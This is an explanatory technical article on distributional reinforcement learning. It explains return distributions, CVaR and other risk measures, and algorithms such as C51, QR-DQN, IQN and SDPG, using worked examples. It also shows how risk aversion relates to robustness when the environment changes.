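# Risk-averse and robust distributional reinforcement learning in changed environments

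## What is a return distribution, and what counts as a perturbed environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Most of its algorithms estimate the average long-run reward of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the whole probability distribution of an action's long-run reward, which shows how often the action ends badly, and how badly. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) lists healthcare, navigation and the discovery of algorithms among applications of the method. A risk-averse agent uses the distribution to avoid actions whose worst outcomes are especially bad. Two separate questions are whether this caution also protects the agent when its working environment differs from the one it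 trained in, and whether learning the distribution helps an agent that is not risk-averse.

### The return and its distribution

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines with five parts. A state describes the agent's current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car. An action is a choice available to the agent. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r gives the agent a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly randomised, for picking an action in each state.

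The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some point onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The same policy from the same state yields different returns on different runs because the transitions are random. The usual way to compare actions is to use the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the mean return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An expected-value learner estimates only this mean. Examples are DQN, a neural-network agent best known for playing Atari games, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which is common in simulated robotics.

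In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) studied the random return Z(s, a) rather than only its mean, Q(s, a). They called the distribution of Z(s, a) the "value distribution". *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used "return distribution" instead, describing it as technically more correct. The newer name also avoids confusion, because "value" elsewhere in the field means an average. Distributional learners such as C51, QR-DQN and IQN approximate the return distribution for each state and action, but these three differ in how they represent it.

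Bellemare and colleagues stressed that Z describes the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about what that environment is like. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, while uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the two. Under one fixed set of transition probabilities, the return has a distribution whose mean is a single number. If the agent does not know which transition probabilities hold, the mean also has a distribution, with one value for each candidate model. More data narrows the distribution over means but does not change the spread of returns. A return distribution learned in a simulator therefore describes the randomness in that simulator and contains no direct information about any other environment.

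### Two roads and a measure of bad luck

Suppose a vehicle must choose between two roads. The short road returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −100, for a crash, with probability 0.02. The long road always returns 5. The mean return of the short road is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so an expected-value learner takes it. Such a learner could not distinguish the short road from a long one that always returned 7.8. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the distributional view matters for risk because two actions can have the same mean and very different risk profiles.

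A risk-averse agent needs a criterion that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The most common one in this literature is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, so that α = 1 gives the ordinary mean and a smaller α is more cautious. Take α = 0.1. The worst tenth of trips on the short road consists of the crashes, which make up 2% of all trips, and another 8% that end well:

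(0.02 × (−100) + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = −12

The CVaR of the long road is 5 at every level α. An agent that maximises the mean takes the short road, but one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the long road. Even a moderately risk-averse agent would take the long road, because the CVaR of the short road is 10 − 2.2/α for α ≥ 0.02, which is below 5 when α is less than 0.44.

For a general definition, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, start from quantiles. The value at risk VaR(u) is the smallest return z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least u. CVaR averages these quantiles over the worst fraction:

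CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

On the short road VaR(u) is −100 for u up to 0.02 and 10 above that, and the integral again gives −12.

Many papers define CVaR in shorthand as "the mean of all returns at or below VaR(α)", which is correct for continuous distributions but can be badly wrong for discrete ones. Here VaR(0.1) is 10, and every trip on the short road returns 10 or less, so the shorthand averages over all trips and gives 7.8, the ordinary risk-neutral mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, addressed this problem for financial losses. Their formula counts only enough of the probability at the quantile to bring the total to α, which restores the value of −12. They also proved that CVaR is the same quantity as expected shortfall, a name often used in finance.

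VaR alone is a poor criterion for the vehicle. At level 0.1, the short road scores higher, 10 against 5, and would still do so if a crash lowered the return by 10,000. Acerbi and Tasche object that VaR ignores how severe the worst outcomes are, and that the VaR of two combined positions can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. CVaR has neither defect. It is a coherent risk measure, meaning it obeys four axioms: returns that are never negative carry no positive risk, combining two positions never adds risk beyond the sum of their risks, scaling the returns scales the risk by the same factor, and adding a certain amount lowers the risk by that amount. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes CVaR as a mean under a worst-case reweighting of the outcomes, and this form links CVaR mathematically to changed environments.

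The original papers do not all define α in the same direction. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), α = 0 gives the ordinary mean, so α = 0.9 in that paper corresponds to 0.1 in the convention of Mead and colleagues.

The two roads resemble published test problems. In the Guarded Maze, which Mead and colleagues use, the shortest path to the goal runs through a guarded zone with a random penalty. The designers set the penalties so that the policy with the highest mean return ignores the guard, while the policy with the best CVaR goes around the zone. In Mead and colleagues' betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which wins with probability 0.8. Staking everything each time gives the highest mean, but the player then ends with 1,024 tokens about 26% of the time and with nothing otherwise.

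Mead and colleagues apply CVaR once, to the return of a whole episode, which makes it a static risk measure. A nested (or dynamic) measure applies the criterion again at every step. The two-road choice involves a single decision, so both measures give the same result there, but over several decisions they can lead to different policies.

### Nominal and perturbed environments

The nominal environment is the one in which the agent trains, very often a simulator. A perturbed environment is a test environment that differs from it. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy learned in the nominal environment might fail catastrophically after small changes, and they name robotics, autonomous driving, clinical trials and investment as fields where this matters most. The changes that an experimenter can make fall into five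 kinds:

- Action noise: the environment executes something other than the chosen action. The wheels turn a few degrees too far, or a random action occasionally replaces the intended one.
- Changed physical parameters, such as mass, friction or motor strength. Ice on the short road might raise the crash probability from 0.02 to 0.06.
- Observation noise: the world behaves as before, but the agent misreads its state.
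- Changed layout: walls, obstacles or goals stand in new places. A landslide may block the long road, in which case the cautious agent is the one in trouble.
- Changed rewards: the same events occur at a different price.

These perturbations change different parts of the model. Action noise and changed physical parameters alter the transition probabilities. For instance, if a uniformly random action replaces the chosen one with probability ε, the new transition probabilities are 1 − ε times the old ones plus ε times their average over all actions. A new layout also alters them, often drastically, and can take the agent into states it never saw in training. Observation noise corrupts the policy's input without changing the transition probabilities. Changed rewards alter only r. Robustness to one kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the others.

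To protect a policy against changes in the transition probabilities, a designer first has to say which changes count. An uncertainty set is the collection of transition probabilities against which the policy is meant to hold up. Chen and colleagues construct it around the nominal environment: for each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states within a distance σ of the nominal distribution. They then score a policy by its worst-case mean return,

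V(π, σ) = the lowest mean return of π over all P in the uncertainty set,

and a distributionally robust agent looks for the policy with the highest such score. The quantity inside the minimum is an ordinary mean, with no tail in it.

If the set allows any crash probability up to 0.06 on the short road and leaves the long road unchanged, the worst-case mean of the short road is 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4, and the robust agent takes the long road for its certain 5. This choice depends heavily on the shape of the set. Chen and colleagues analyse two distances. One is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of 0.04 again permits a crash probability of 0.06 on the short road, but it also permits one of 0.04 on the long road, where the nominal environment has none. If a crash costs 100 there too, the worst-case mean of the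 long road is 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8, and the robust agent goes back to the short road. The other distance, the χ² divergence, rules out outcomes whose nominal probability is zero. The long road then keeps its mean of 5, and a radius of about 0.082 lowers the short road's worst-case mean to 3.4. Calling a policy "robust" is therefore uninformative unless the set is named. Chen and colleagues also limit their sets to transition probabilities, leaving out uncertain rewards for simplicity, so the guarantee does not cover changed rewards or observation noise.

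Three phrases that use the word "distribution" are easy to confuse. Distributional learning means estimating the distribution of returns. Distribution shift means that the states and transitions the agent meets in use follow different probabilities from those in training. Distributional robustness is the design goal of performing well under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, and it does not require the agent to learn a return distribution. For example, the robust algorithm of Chen and colleagues stores a single number for each state and action. C51 learns a return distribution, but it chooses actions by their mean return and uses no uncertainty set.

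### Four agents and two ways to score them

To find out what protects an agent in a perturbed environment, an experimenter needs to train at least four agents in the same nominal environment and test them on the same changes.

| Agent | What it estimates | How it chooses | Choice between the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value | Mean return | Highest mean | Short |
| Distributional, risk-neutral | Return distribution | Highest mean | Short |
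| Distributional, risk-averse | Return distribution | Highest CVaR, here at α = 0.1 | Long |
| Expected-value, trained for robustness | Worst-case mean return | Highest worst-case mean | Long, if only the short road can get worse |

The expected-value agent and the risk-neutral distributional agent both choose actions by mean return, so a difference between them comes from learning the distribution. The risk-neutral and risk-averse distributional agents both learn a return distribution, so a difference between them comes from risk aversion. An experiment that only compares a risk-averse distributional agent with DQN changes both factors, so either could explain a better result. The robust expected-value agent also belongs in the comparison because it may offer the same protection without a return distribution. It can be trained without an explicit uncertainty set; for example, Mead and colleagues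 mention a line of work that trains the agent alongside an adversary that disturbs the dynamics.

In the two-road case, where one can calculate everything exactly, learning the distribution makes no difference to an agent that maximises the mean. Bellemare and colleagues argue that it still has a central role because it makes learning more stable when the agent has to approximate, as any agent with a neural network does. If they are right, the agent does better because its estimates are better, not because it is more cautious.

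The choice of score can also decide the result. Let the crash probability on the short road rise after training while the policies stay fixed:

| Crash probability | Mean return, short road | Drop from nominal mean | CVaR at α = 0.1, short road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (nominal) | 7.8 | 0 | −12 |
| 0.04 | 5.6 | 2.2 | −34 |
| 0.06 | 3.4 | 4.4 | −56 |

The long road has a mean of 5, a drop of 0 and a CVaR of 5 in every row. At a crash probability of 0.04, the short road has a drop of 2.2, so the cautious agent on the long road looks more robust. But the short road still has the higher mean, 5.6 against 5. The drop and the mean both favor the long road only when the crash probability is above about 0.045.

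The drop measures sensitivity to the change, while the absolute return measures how well the agent does after it, which is normally what someone choosing an agent to deploy wants to know. The drop alone also rewards inactivity, since a vehicle that never leaves the garage returns 0 in every environment and shows no drop. The absolute return can favor an agent that was better trained but is no less sensitive to the change. Reporting the nominal return next to the perturbed one lets a reader see the absolute return and calculate the drop. However, the perturbed return is usually an average over test runs, and by CVaR at α = 0.1 instead, the long road is best in every row of the table.

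## How does an agent learn the return distribution and act cautiously on it?

In principle, an agent could estimate a return distribution by running the same policy thousands of times from every state and recording the results. This takes far too many runs. Distributional learners therefore use the same shortcut as expected-value learners, which improve the estimate for one state with the help of the estimate for the next. For the mean, the rule is the Bellman equation:

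Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

Here R is the reward, S′ is the random next state and A′ is the action that the policy takes there. Bellemare and colleagues took the expectations away and worked with the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴰ means equality in distribution, which means that the two sides have the same probability distribution but may have different outcomes (*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The rolls of two fair dice are equal in this sense, although they usually show different numbers.

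Suppose the vehicle from the two-road example first drives to the junction, for a reward of −1, and then takes the short road, with γ = 0.9. Discounting shrinks the two possible returns from 10 and −100 to 9 and −90, and the reward then shifts them to 8 and −91. The probabilities stay at 0.98 and 0.02. If the first drive could end in several places, the new distribution would be a mixture of the shifted distributions for each place, weighted by the transition probabilities.

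For a fixed policy, repeating this update leads to the true return distribution from any starting guess. Bellemare and colleagues proved this with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. Each update shrinks the largest distance between the estimated and true distributions, over all states and actions, to at most γ times its previous value.

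The guarantee weakens when the agent also improves its policy. The mean returns still converge quickly, but the return distributions may never converge. In a counterexample by Bellemare and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 0, so they tie for an agent that maximises the mean. An awkward tie-breaking rule then makes the return distribution for the preceding state alternate forever between a certain 0 and an equal chance of 1 or −1. This doesn't change a risk-neutral agent's expected return, but the lower tail that a cautious agent would use changes at every update.

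### C51 fixes the returns and learns their probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm has to choose a simplified form. C51 uses 51 fixed returns, called atoms, and a neural network that outputs a probability for each of them. In the Atari experiments the atoms ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. One update has four steps:

1. The agent draws a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) from memory and finds the action in s′ with the highest mean return.
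2. It moves every atom z of that action's distribution to r + γz. Anything outside the range from −10 to 10 goes to the nearer end.
3. The moved atoms now lie between the fixed ones, so the agent divides the probability of each between its two neighbours, with the nearer one getting more. This step is the projection.
4. The agent adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ(s, a), where mᵢ is the projected probability of atom i and pᵢ is the network's current prediction. The loss is lowest when the two agree.

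For example, if r = 1, γ = 0.99 and an atom at 2 has probability 0.1, the atom moves to 2.98, between the fixed atoms at 2.8 and 3.2. The projection splits the 0.1 between them, giving 0.055 (55%) to the atom at 2.8 and 0.045 (45%) to the atom at 3.2.

The projection began as a heuristic. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* later connected it to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and proved that a sample-based version converges. More recently, *XQCfD* (2026) used the same projection and loss to train the critic of a continuous-control agent.

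The fixed range is a serious restriction for a cautious agent, because the designer has to know in advance how bad the worst return can be. With atoms from −10 to 10, C51 would record the crash on the short road as −10 instead of −100. The short road's CVaR at α = 0.1 would then be (0.02 × (−10) + 0.08 × 10) / 0.1 = 6, above the long road's 5, so even the cautious agent would take the short road. The projection also widens the distribution slightly, as in the example, where it split a single return of 2.98 into two different returns.

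### QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned this representation around. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, gives each of N returns the same probability, 1/N, and the network learns where the returns lie. The estimate θᵢ stands for the quantile at level

τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N,

so that with N = 4 the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. These midpoints give the smallest Wasserstein distance that N equally likely returns can achieve. The method needs neither a preset range nor a projection onto fixed atoms.

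To learn a quantile from samples, QR-DQN penalises errors unequally. Let u be the target minus the estimate. The quantile Huber loss is

ρ(u) = |τ − 1{u < 0}| × L(u),

where 1{u < 0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, and

L(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise.

The loss weights an error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. (Dabney and colleagues swap these weights in their prose, but their formula matches the weights given here.) The constant κ makes the loss smooth around zero, and they set it to 1 in their better-scoring version.

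For example, an agent with N = 4 might have current estimates of −4, 2, 5 and 8. It receives r = 1 with γ = 0.9, and one of the quantiles for the best next action is 2, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The errors are 6.8, 0.8, −2.2 and −5.2. Each estimate moves towards the target by the product of the step size, its weight and the error, with the error limited to between −1 and 1. The table uses a step size of 0.4 and also shows how a very bad target of −50 would change the same starting estimates.

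| Level τ | Estimate | After a target of 2.8 | After a target of −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −4 | −3.95 | −4.35 |
| 0.375 | 2 | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.625 | 5 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 7.95 | 7.95 |

The lowest estimate rises by 0.05 after the better target but falls by 0.35 after the bad one, seven times as far. It therefore settles where about one target in eight lies below it, which is the meaning of a quantile at level 0.125. The actual algorithm uses each of the N next-state quantiles as a target and averages the losses.

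The agent needs more quantiles to capture rarer events. On the short road, the crash has a probability of 0.02, which is below the lowest of four quantile levels, 0.125. Even with perfectly accurate quantiles, an agent with only four would record 10 for all of them and miss the crash. With 200 quantiles, the number Dabney and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, four would lie at −100 and the other 196 at 10.

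### IQN takes the quantile level as an input

With QR-DQN, the designer chooses the quantile levels before training. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) made the level τ an input to the network, so their agent, IQN, can estimate the quantile at any level between 0 and 1.

The network first turns τ into 64 numbers, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and passes them through a small trainable layer. It multiplies the result, element by element, with the features computed from the screen image. The remaining layers use the product to estimate the quantile of each action's return at level τ.

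In training, the agent draws one set of random quantile levels for the current state and another for the next state, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair with one level from each set. On six Atari games, eight levels in each set gave most of the long-run benefit. The number of quantiles no longer limits the distribution's accuracy, but network size and the amount of training still do.

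### From quantiles to a cautious choice

C51 and QR-DQN both choose the action with the highest mean, and so does IQN in its standard form. To make a quantile agent cautious, a designer can leave the representation alone and change how the agent scores each action. With N equally likely quantiles, CVaR at level α is the average of the lowest αN of them. For the short road with N = 200 and α = 0.1, this is the average of the lowest 20:

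(4 × (−100) + 16 × 10) / 20 = −12,

which is the exact value.

IQN can compute the same average by sampling. A risk-neutral agent draws its levels τ uniformly from 0 to 1 and averages the resulting returns. If it draws them from 0 to α instead, the average is an estimate of CVaR. Dabney and colleagues used 32 levels for each decision in their IQN experiments. If an agent drew 32 levels from the whole interval, about half of its decisions on the short road would include no level in the crash region. If it drew them from 0 to 0.1, fewer than one in a thousand decisions would include none.

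The agent uses the cautious rule both when it acts and when it picks the next action for the training target. It still trains on levels from the whole interval, so it learns the complete return distribution of a cautious policy. But choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step does not generally give the best CVaR for the whole return.

CVaR is one of a family called distortion risk measures. Each member has a function g that maps the uniformly drawn level τ to another level, and the score of an action is

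the average of Z at level g(τ), with τ uniform on [0, 1].

For CVaR, g(τ) = ατ. The actuary Shaun Wang proposed a measure that uses g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and a negative η makes the agent cautious. For negative η, the power formula is g(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)). Norm(3) replaces τ with the average of three uniform draws, which reduces the influence of both tails.

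In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) tried these measures on a robot arm. With their parameter values, the long road in the two-road choice scores 5 under every measure.

| Measure | Weight on the crash | Score of the short road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 7.8 | Short |
| Norm(3) | below 0.0001 | 10.0 | Short |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0.05 | 4.5 | Long |
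| Power, η = −2 | 0.059 | 3.5 | Long |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.2 | Long |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.096 | −0.6 | Long |

CVaR gives no weight to quantiles above level α, so two actions with the same bad tail get the same value even if their good outcomes are very different. Wang's measure gives every quantile some weight, although the weight becomes tiny near the top. The agent is cautious if g(τ) is never above τ, because it then always uses the same quantile or a lower one. Both the IQN paper and Bodnar and colleagues associate concave functions with risk aversion, which is correct for the inverse of g, the function that reweights cumulative probabilities, but not for g itself.

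Another way to penalise risk is to subtract a multiple of the spread. Poupart (2021), in *Distributional RL*, a set of lecture slides, lists the mean minus λ times the variance. Using the standard deviation instead keeps both terms in the same units. With learned quantiles, the score is

mean(θ) − λ × sd(θ).

The short road's return has a standard deviation of 15.4, so the agent prefers the long road once λ is above about 0.18. This score is easy to compute, but it penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. For example, a third road that returns 5 with probability 0.98 and 105 with probability 0.02 is never worse than the long road, which always returns 5. The third road's return has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 14, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 0 and the agent chooses the long road instead. CVaR would never rank the third road below the long road.

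Dabney and colleagues tested cautious versions of IQN on six Atari games and judged each version by its mean score. Caution raised the score substantially on Asterix and Assault, but CVaR at α = 0.1 lowered it on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The researchers did not establish why caution helped, but suggested that it may simply keep the player alive longer, which brings more points in many games. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the agents had learned to manage risk as such.

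### Continuous actions and the SDPG algorithm

An Atari agent can score each of its few actions and pick the best, but a walking robot has to choose motor torques from a continuous range and cannot score them all. Bodnar and colleagues solved this with a search in which the agent samples 64 candidate actions, concentrates on the region where the best ones lie, and samples again. Some of their very conservative policies ended the episode at once. In their task, each time step carries a small penalty and a failed grasp earns nothing, so ending immediately is the best choice for a robot that considers only the worst case.

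The more common solution is an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic estimates the returns of an action, and the actor outputs an action for each state. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* applies CVaR to an actor-critic algorithm called sample-based distributional policy gradient (SDPG). SDPG's critic, G, represents the return distribution with samples. It takes a state, an action and a random number q from a normal distribution, and outputs one possible return. Drawing q repeatedly gives returns that follow the learned distribution.

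One round of training, with α converted to the convention used here, goes as follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy plus some random noise for exploration, and stores the transition. It then draws a batch of 256 stored transitions (s, a, r, s′).
2. For each transition, it draws 51 random numbers and computes target returns r + γG(q, s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's action in s′. Slower-moving copies of both networks, called target networks, supply these values.
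3. With 51 fresh random numbers, the critic generates returns for the stored state and action.
4. The agent sorts these returns in ascending order, so that the j-th smallest can serve as the quantile at level (2j − 1)/102.
5. It updates the critic with the quantile Huber loss, comparing every sorted return with every target.
6. It computes the empirical CVaR, (1/αn) × (the sum of the lowest αn returns, rounded down to a whole number), with n = 51. At α = 0.1 this uses the five lowest.
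7. It updates the actor in the direction that raises this CVaR, and then updates the target networks.

The seventh step relies on the chain rule. The critic is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how each sampled return would change if the action changed slightly. It averages these slopes over the lowest returns only, and multiplies the result by the slope of the action with respect to the actor's parameters:

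actor gradient = ∇(action with respect to parameters) × ∇(empirical CVaR with respect to action)

Suppose a little more torque would raise each of the five lowest returns at a rate of 2 and lower each of the other 46 at a rate of 1. The mean return would then fall at a rate of (46 − 10)/51, or about 0.7, so a risk-neutral actor would reduce the torque. The empirical CVaR would rise at a rate of about 2, so the risk-averse actor would increase it. The two algorithms are otherwise the same. Their designers compared them on three simulated walking tasks with noise in the motors.

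### Critics that assume a normal distribution

Another option is for the critic to output only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, under the assumption that returns follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Worst cases policy gradients (WCPG) works this way. The name distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC) refers to more than one algorithm; some versions have a Gaussian critic and others learn quantiles.

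The attraction is that CVaR then has a closed formula:

CVaR(α) = μ − σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The agent needs no sampling or sorting. At α = 0.1 the formula reduces to μ − 1.755σ, so a Gaussian critic with CVaR is just the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A smaller α raises the multiple but adds no information about the tail.

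The short road shows how far off this can be. Its true mean is 7.8 and its true standard deviation 15.4, and even a Gaussian critic that has learned both perfectly gets the tail wrong:

| Level α | True CVaR | CVaR under the Gaussian assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −12 | −19.2 |
| 0.02 | −100 | −29.5 |

The Gaussian formula is too pessimistic about the worst tenth of trips and far too optimistic about the worst fiftieth. More data would not correct either error, because both come from the assumed shape. According to the risk-averse SDPG paper, restricting the distribution to a Gaussian may undermine the advantages of learning a distribution.

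How much this matters depends on the task. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that the distributions C51 learned on Atari games were often close to Gaussian. But in a Space Invaders situation where firing too early would lose the game, the distributions for the losing actions had considerable probability at zero, separate from the returns for survival. A Gaussian can't represent this kind of gap, which rare disasters such as crashes and falls are likely to produce.

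Quantile critics avoid the assumption and also work with continuous actions. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) trains its critics with QR-DQN's quantile regression. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) uses the same representation in a risk-averse agent. But these critics have to learn each part of the tail from data, and few samples reach the tail at small α, so their errors can also be large.

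### Agents with an adjustable risk level

All the cautious agents so far are trained for one risk level, α. A user who wants a different α could average a different share of the learned quantiles, but the result would be inconsistent, because the learned returns are those of an agent that keeps acting at the old level. For example, a driver who plans to be careful after the next junction expects a safer trip from there than a driver who plans to be reckless.

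Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, gave the risk level to the networks as an input. Their agent, RC-DSAC, extends a version of DSAC that learns quantiles. They designed it for mobile robots, where a policy cautious enough to avoid frightening pedestrians might be too cautious to pass through a narrow corridor, and training a separate policy for each setting takes a lot of computation.

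The actor receives the state and α. The critic receives the state, the action, the quantile level τ and α, so it can learn a different return distribution for each degree of caution. The networks encode both α and τ as cosine features like those in IQN. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws α uniformly from 0 to 1 and keeps it fixed so that the agent acts with the same degree of caution throughout the episode. A second version uses the power formula, with its parameter drawn from −2 to 0.

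Choi and colleagues compared two ways of reusing the stored experience. The "stored" variant trains on each transition with the α used when the robot collected it. The "resampling" variant draws a new α for each transition at every update, so one drive through a corridor can train the networks for many risk levels. Resampling is valid because the robot's motion and reward after a given action do not depend on α. The later actions do depend on α, but the networks supply them for the new value. In the study's navigation tests, the resampling variant had fewer collisions overall.

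Like other soft actor-critic methods, RC-DSAC adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to the return, so its critic learns the distribution of rewards and bonuses together. The risk measure therefore applies to this combined return, whose worst tail can differ from that of the rewards alone.

After training, the operator can set α to any value in the range, and the robot changes its behaviour without further learning. The operator has to choose a value that suits the robot's environment, because RC-DSAC has no mechanism for choosing α.

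## Why would caution about bad luck protect against a changed environment?

The return distribution learned in a simulator determines the agent's mean return in any environment where the same outcomes occur with different probabilities, although it can't be used to predict which environment the agent will meet. CVaR is the lowest of these mean returns when the probabilities can change only within a limit set by α. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore also guarding against changes within that limit, even if its designer did not intend this.

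### CVaR as a worst-case mean

The link comes from a theorem about coherent risk measures, the dual representation. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives it for a finite number of outcomes:

ρ(G) = the lowest E_Q[G] over all Q in the risk envelope

Here E_Q[G] is the mean return when the outcomes have probabilities Q. The risk envelope is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and each coherent risk measure has its own. For CVaR at level α, it contains every distribution Q with

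Q(ω) ≤ P(ω) / α for every outcome ω,

where P(ω) is the nominal probability. In other words, no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before.

This gives CVaR because the mean is lowest when the probability of the worst outcome is raised to its cap, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other choice leaves some probability on a better outcome that could have gone to a worse one. The outcomes that receive probability had a total nominal probability of α, counting only part of the last one if necessary. That probability is multiplied by 1/α, so the result is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns.

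On the short road at α = 0.1, the crash probability may rise from 0.02 to 0.2. The mean return then becomes

0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12,

which is the CVaR calculated earlier. The long road has only one outcome, so there is nothing to reweight and its worst-case mean stays at 5.

The short road's mean return falls to 5, equal to the long road's, when the crash probability reaches about 4.5%. The envelope reaches that probability when 0.02/α = 0.045, which gives the familiar threshold of α ≈ 0.44. Setting α below 0.44 means requiring the short road to keep the higher mean return even if crashes become 2.3 times as frequent.

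Other cautious measures also have envelopes. In the earlier table of risk measures for the short road, the weight each cautious measure puts on the crash is the highest crash probability its envelope allows. For Wang's measure with η = −0.75, this is 0.096. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) describes the general pattern for weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. An event with nominal probability t may have a probability of up to h(t) in the worst case, where h is a concave function that rises from 0 to 1. For CVaR, h(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. Osogami wanted the wider class because CVaR at a small α ignores the good outcomes completely.

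CVaR is the minimum mean return over the envelope, so a policy with a CVaR of c in the nominal environment has a mean return of at least c in any environment where no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as it was in the nominal one. This bound applies to the mean return after the change, not to the drop from the nominal mean.

CVaR in the changed environment can be lower than the floor, but it can be bounded too. If the change makes each outcome at most k times as likely, CVaR at level α in the new environment is at least CVaR at level α/k in the old one, because the factors k and 1/α multiply. For example, tripling the crash probability on the short road to 0.06 gives a CVaR of −56 at α = 0.1. This equals the nominal CVaR at α = 0.1/3, which is 10 − 2.2/(0.1/3) = −56.

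### A budget for the whole trajectory

A change in an actual environment affects individual transitions, whereas CVaR applies to the return of a whole episode. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected the two. They considered an adversary, an imagined opponent who multiplies the transition probability at each step t by a factor δₜ. The adversary has a budget η ≥ 1, and every trajectory of n steps has to satisfy

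δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ ≤ η.

The changed transition probabilities must still add up to 1 at every step. Chow and colleagues state their theorem for costs. For returns, it becomes:

CVaR of the return at level 1/η = the lowest mean return that an adversary with budget η can cause

The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. The adversary therefore multiplies the trajectory's probability by the product of the factors. This product is never negative, never exceeds η, and averages 1 over the nominal trajectories. These are exactly the conditions for the CVaR envelope at α = 1/η when the outcomes are whole trajectories.

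With a budget of 10, the adversary can make one bad transition ten times as likely, or make each of ten transitions in a row about 1.26 times as likely, since 1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10. A transition that becomes less likely frees some of the budget for later ones. As Chow and colleagues put it, the worst cannot happen at every step. They compare their budget with an earlier model that limits the number of transitions that can go wrong along a trajectory.

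In their theorem, Chow and colleagues write each factor as if it depended only on the current state and the next one. Grand-Clément derives the same equivalence with changed transition probabilities that may depend on the whole history, and in general this dependence is necessary. Suppose a vehicle makes two drives with a stop in between, and each is late with probability 0.5. Lateness reduces the return by 4 on the first drive and 6 on the second, so the return is 0, −4, −6 or −10 with equal probability. At α = 0.75, CVaR is the mean of the three worst returns, −6.67. To reach this mean, the adversary must make the second drive late for certain if the first was on time, but only half the time if the first was late. If the vehicle's state at the stop doesn't record whether the first drive was late, an adversary who sees only that state can lower the mean only to −6.

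The equivalence holds for any fixed policy, however the agent found it. This includes the policies of IQN and SDPG, provided that one calculates the CVaR from the true return distribution. It does not imply that these agents find the policy with the best CVaR. (The planning algorithm that Chow and colleagues propose in the same paper has a flaw of its own, but this leaves the theorem intact.)

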